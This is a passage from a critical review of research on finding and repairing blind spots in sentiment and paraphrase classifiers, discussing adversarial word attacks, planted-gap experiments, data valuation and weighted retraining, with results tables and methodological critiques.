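Lippmann and colleagues also found that confidence in wrong answers fell across the whole range, and they take this as a sign of better calibration. The drop would indicate better calibration if confidence in right answers had stayed high, but their plots cover only the successful attacks, and they report no calibration error. If the classifier also became less sure of its right answers, it would send more correctly classified texts to human reviewers.

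The study also lacks a comparison with retraining BERT on untargeted new texts, such as 500 ordinary film reviews written by GPT-3.5. In *DISCERN*, adding texts of any kind produced most of the gain on one dataset. Relabelling is a useful baseline, but it adds altered copies of existing texts, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from new ones.

It is also unclear whether extrapolation, the more ambitious of the two steps, finds the blind spots it is meant to find, which are those that no known error has revealed. Every retrained classifier learned from both kinds of text at once, so the results don't show what either kind contributed.

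### A check with planted blind spots

The appendix describes a more direct check, in which the researchers created the blind spots themselves. They used film reviews, the word attack and an LSTM (an older type of neural network) with no prior training on other text. They drew 600 positive and 600 negative words at random from published lists, then trained five classifiers. The first was trained without reviews that contained the positive words, the second without reviews that contained the negative words, and the third without reviews that contained words from a half-and-half mixture. For the fourth, they removed a similar number of reviews at random, and they trained the fifth on all the reviews.

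The researchers wrote the hypotheses by hand to describe the planted gaps precisely, and the language model wrote new reviews to fit them.

| Reviews removed | Reviews left | Accuracy before and after | Confident errors before and after | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 88.0%, 88.0% | 1,725, 784 | 55% |
| Random | 2,500 | 78.6%, 78.6% | 3,785, 2,593 | 31% |
| With positive words | 2,439 | 75.1%, 74.3% | 4,607, 1,201 | 74% |
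| With negative words | 3,138 | 76.6%, 77.4% | 4,394, 845 | 81% |
| With words from the mixture | 2,438 | 74.2%, 74.8% | 9,231, 2,331 | 75% |

The three classifiers with planted gaps started with more confident errors than the one with reviews removed at random, but all three ended with fewer. This suggests that texts written for a known gap reduce confident errors more than extra data alone would.

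But confident errors also fell by 55% in the classifier with no planted gap. It may have had natural blind spots that the new reviews covered, or retraining may have lowered its confidence in general. A large fall in confident errors therefore does not by itself show that somebody has identified a particular blind spot.

Retraining barely improved accuracy. Before retraining, the classifier without positive words was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the one that lost reviews at random, and afterwards the difference grew to 4.4 points. The difference shrank from 4.4 to 3.8 points for the mixture and from 1.9 to 1.2 for the negative words. The removed words occur in roughly nine out of ten training reviews, and presumably in a similar share of the test reviews, so most of the difference should have disappeared if the new texts had filled the gaps. The attack's success rate changed by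 less than two percentage points.

Gaps this large are also quite unlike ordinary blind spots. A review with none of hundreds of common opinion words is probably short, so the reviews used to train the classifiers with planted gaps may have been unusually short as well as limited in vocabulary.

The check's main limitation is that it tests whether a blind spot can be repaired, not whether it can be found. The researchers already knew which words were missing, so no participant or language model had to infer this from the errors. A test of discovery would withhold that information and ask people and GPT-3.5 to name the missing kind of review. Counting confident errors separately for unaltered reviews with and without the missing words would then show whether the repair had worked on the reviews it was meant to help.

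### Choosing errors by the value of the text

An attack produces far more errors than need explaining, and Lippmann and colleagues use only some of them. In a Delft thesis that Lippmann co-supervised, Chen tested whether it would help to choose the errors more carefully, using data valuation, which estimates how much each training text contributes to a model's performance. Texts with high values might be of rare or underrepresented kinds, so errors on them might point to blind spots.

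In Chen's program, a value estimator chooses batches of training texts, and a simple classifier learns from them. The estimator receives a reward when the classifier does better on a small validation set. After 2,000 rounds, the program uses the estimator's probability of choosing a text as that text's value. It then attacks the most valuable texts with DeepWordBug, and an OpenAI model explains the resulting errors and writes new texts.

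The values have a second use, in retraining. Instead of treating every text equally, the classifier minimises

(1/*N*) Σ *v*ᵢ*L*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the value of text *i* and *L*ᵢ is the classifier's loss on it. Mistakes on valuable texts therefore count for more.

| New texts | Loss | Confident errors, film reviews | Confident errors, paraphrases | Accuracy, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 10,024 | 387 | 81.0% |
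| From random errors | Ordinary | 9,978 | 371 | 81.7% |
| From high-value texts | Ordinary | 10,404 | 421 | 81.5% |
| None | Weighted | 9,902 | 337 | 69.9% |
| From random errors | Weighted | 9,851 | 387 | 81.5% |
| From high-value texts | Weighted | 9,906 | 313 | 67.4% |

Choosing by value did worse than choosing at random on both datasets, and worse than adding no texts. Chen suggests the chosen texts may have been concentrated in a single blind spot. The definition of value may be part of the problem, because the estimator learns to prefer texts that resemble the validation set. A high value may therefore indicate a typical text rather than one of a neglected kind.

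Weighting the loss reduced confident errors in five of the six comparisons across the two datasets. On paraphrases, however, the two lowest counts came with a drop in accuracy of 11 to 14 percentage points. Average confidence also fell, from 83% to 75% when there were no new texts. Chen concludes that there were fewer confident errors because confidence was lower, not because blind spots were removed. The same explanation could apply to some of the earlier results from Delft, which don't include average confidence.

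A third test applied a classifier trained on email spam to text messages. Weighting the loss cut its confident errors from 1,684 to 1,425, but accuracy fell from 37% to 34%. Random guessing between two classes would be right about 50% of the time, so the classifier was not much use with either loss.

The rows for random errors nearly repeat the original method, apparently with texts from the earlier study. Chen's gain on film reviews was much smaller, at 0.5% compared with the earlier study's 14% for BERT under the same attack. On paraphrases, it was about 4% compared with 6%. Chen trained the classifiers for two passes through the data instead of ten and used a smaller model for paraphrases, so chance is not the only possible reason for the different results. A difference of 16 errors out of 387 is also small enough to come from ordinary variation between training runs.

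The ranking changed again when the threshold was raised to count only errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. On film reviews, high-value texts with a weighted loss did best, cutting these errors by 20%, compared with 12% for random errors with a weighted loss. Chen therefore recommends looking at the whole distribution of confidence, and calls for a shared benchmark with a wide range of blind spots and measures that account for both confidence and accuracy.
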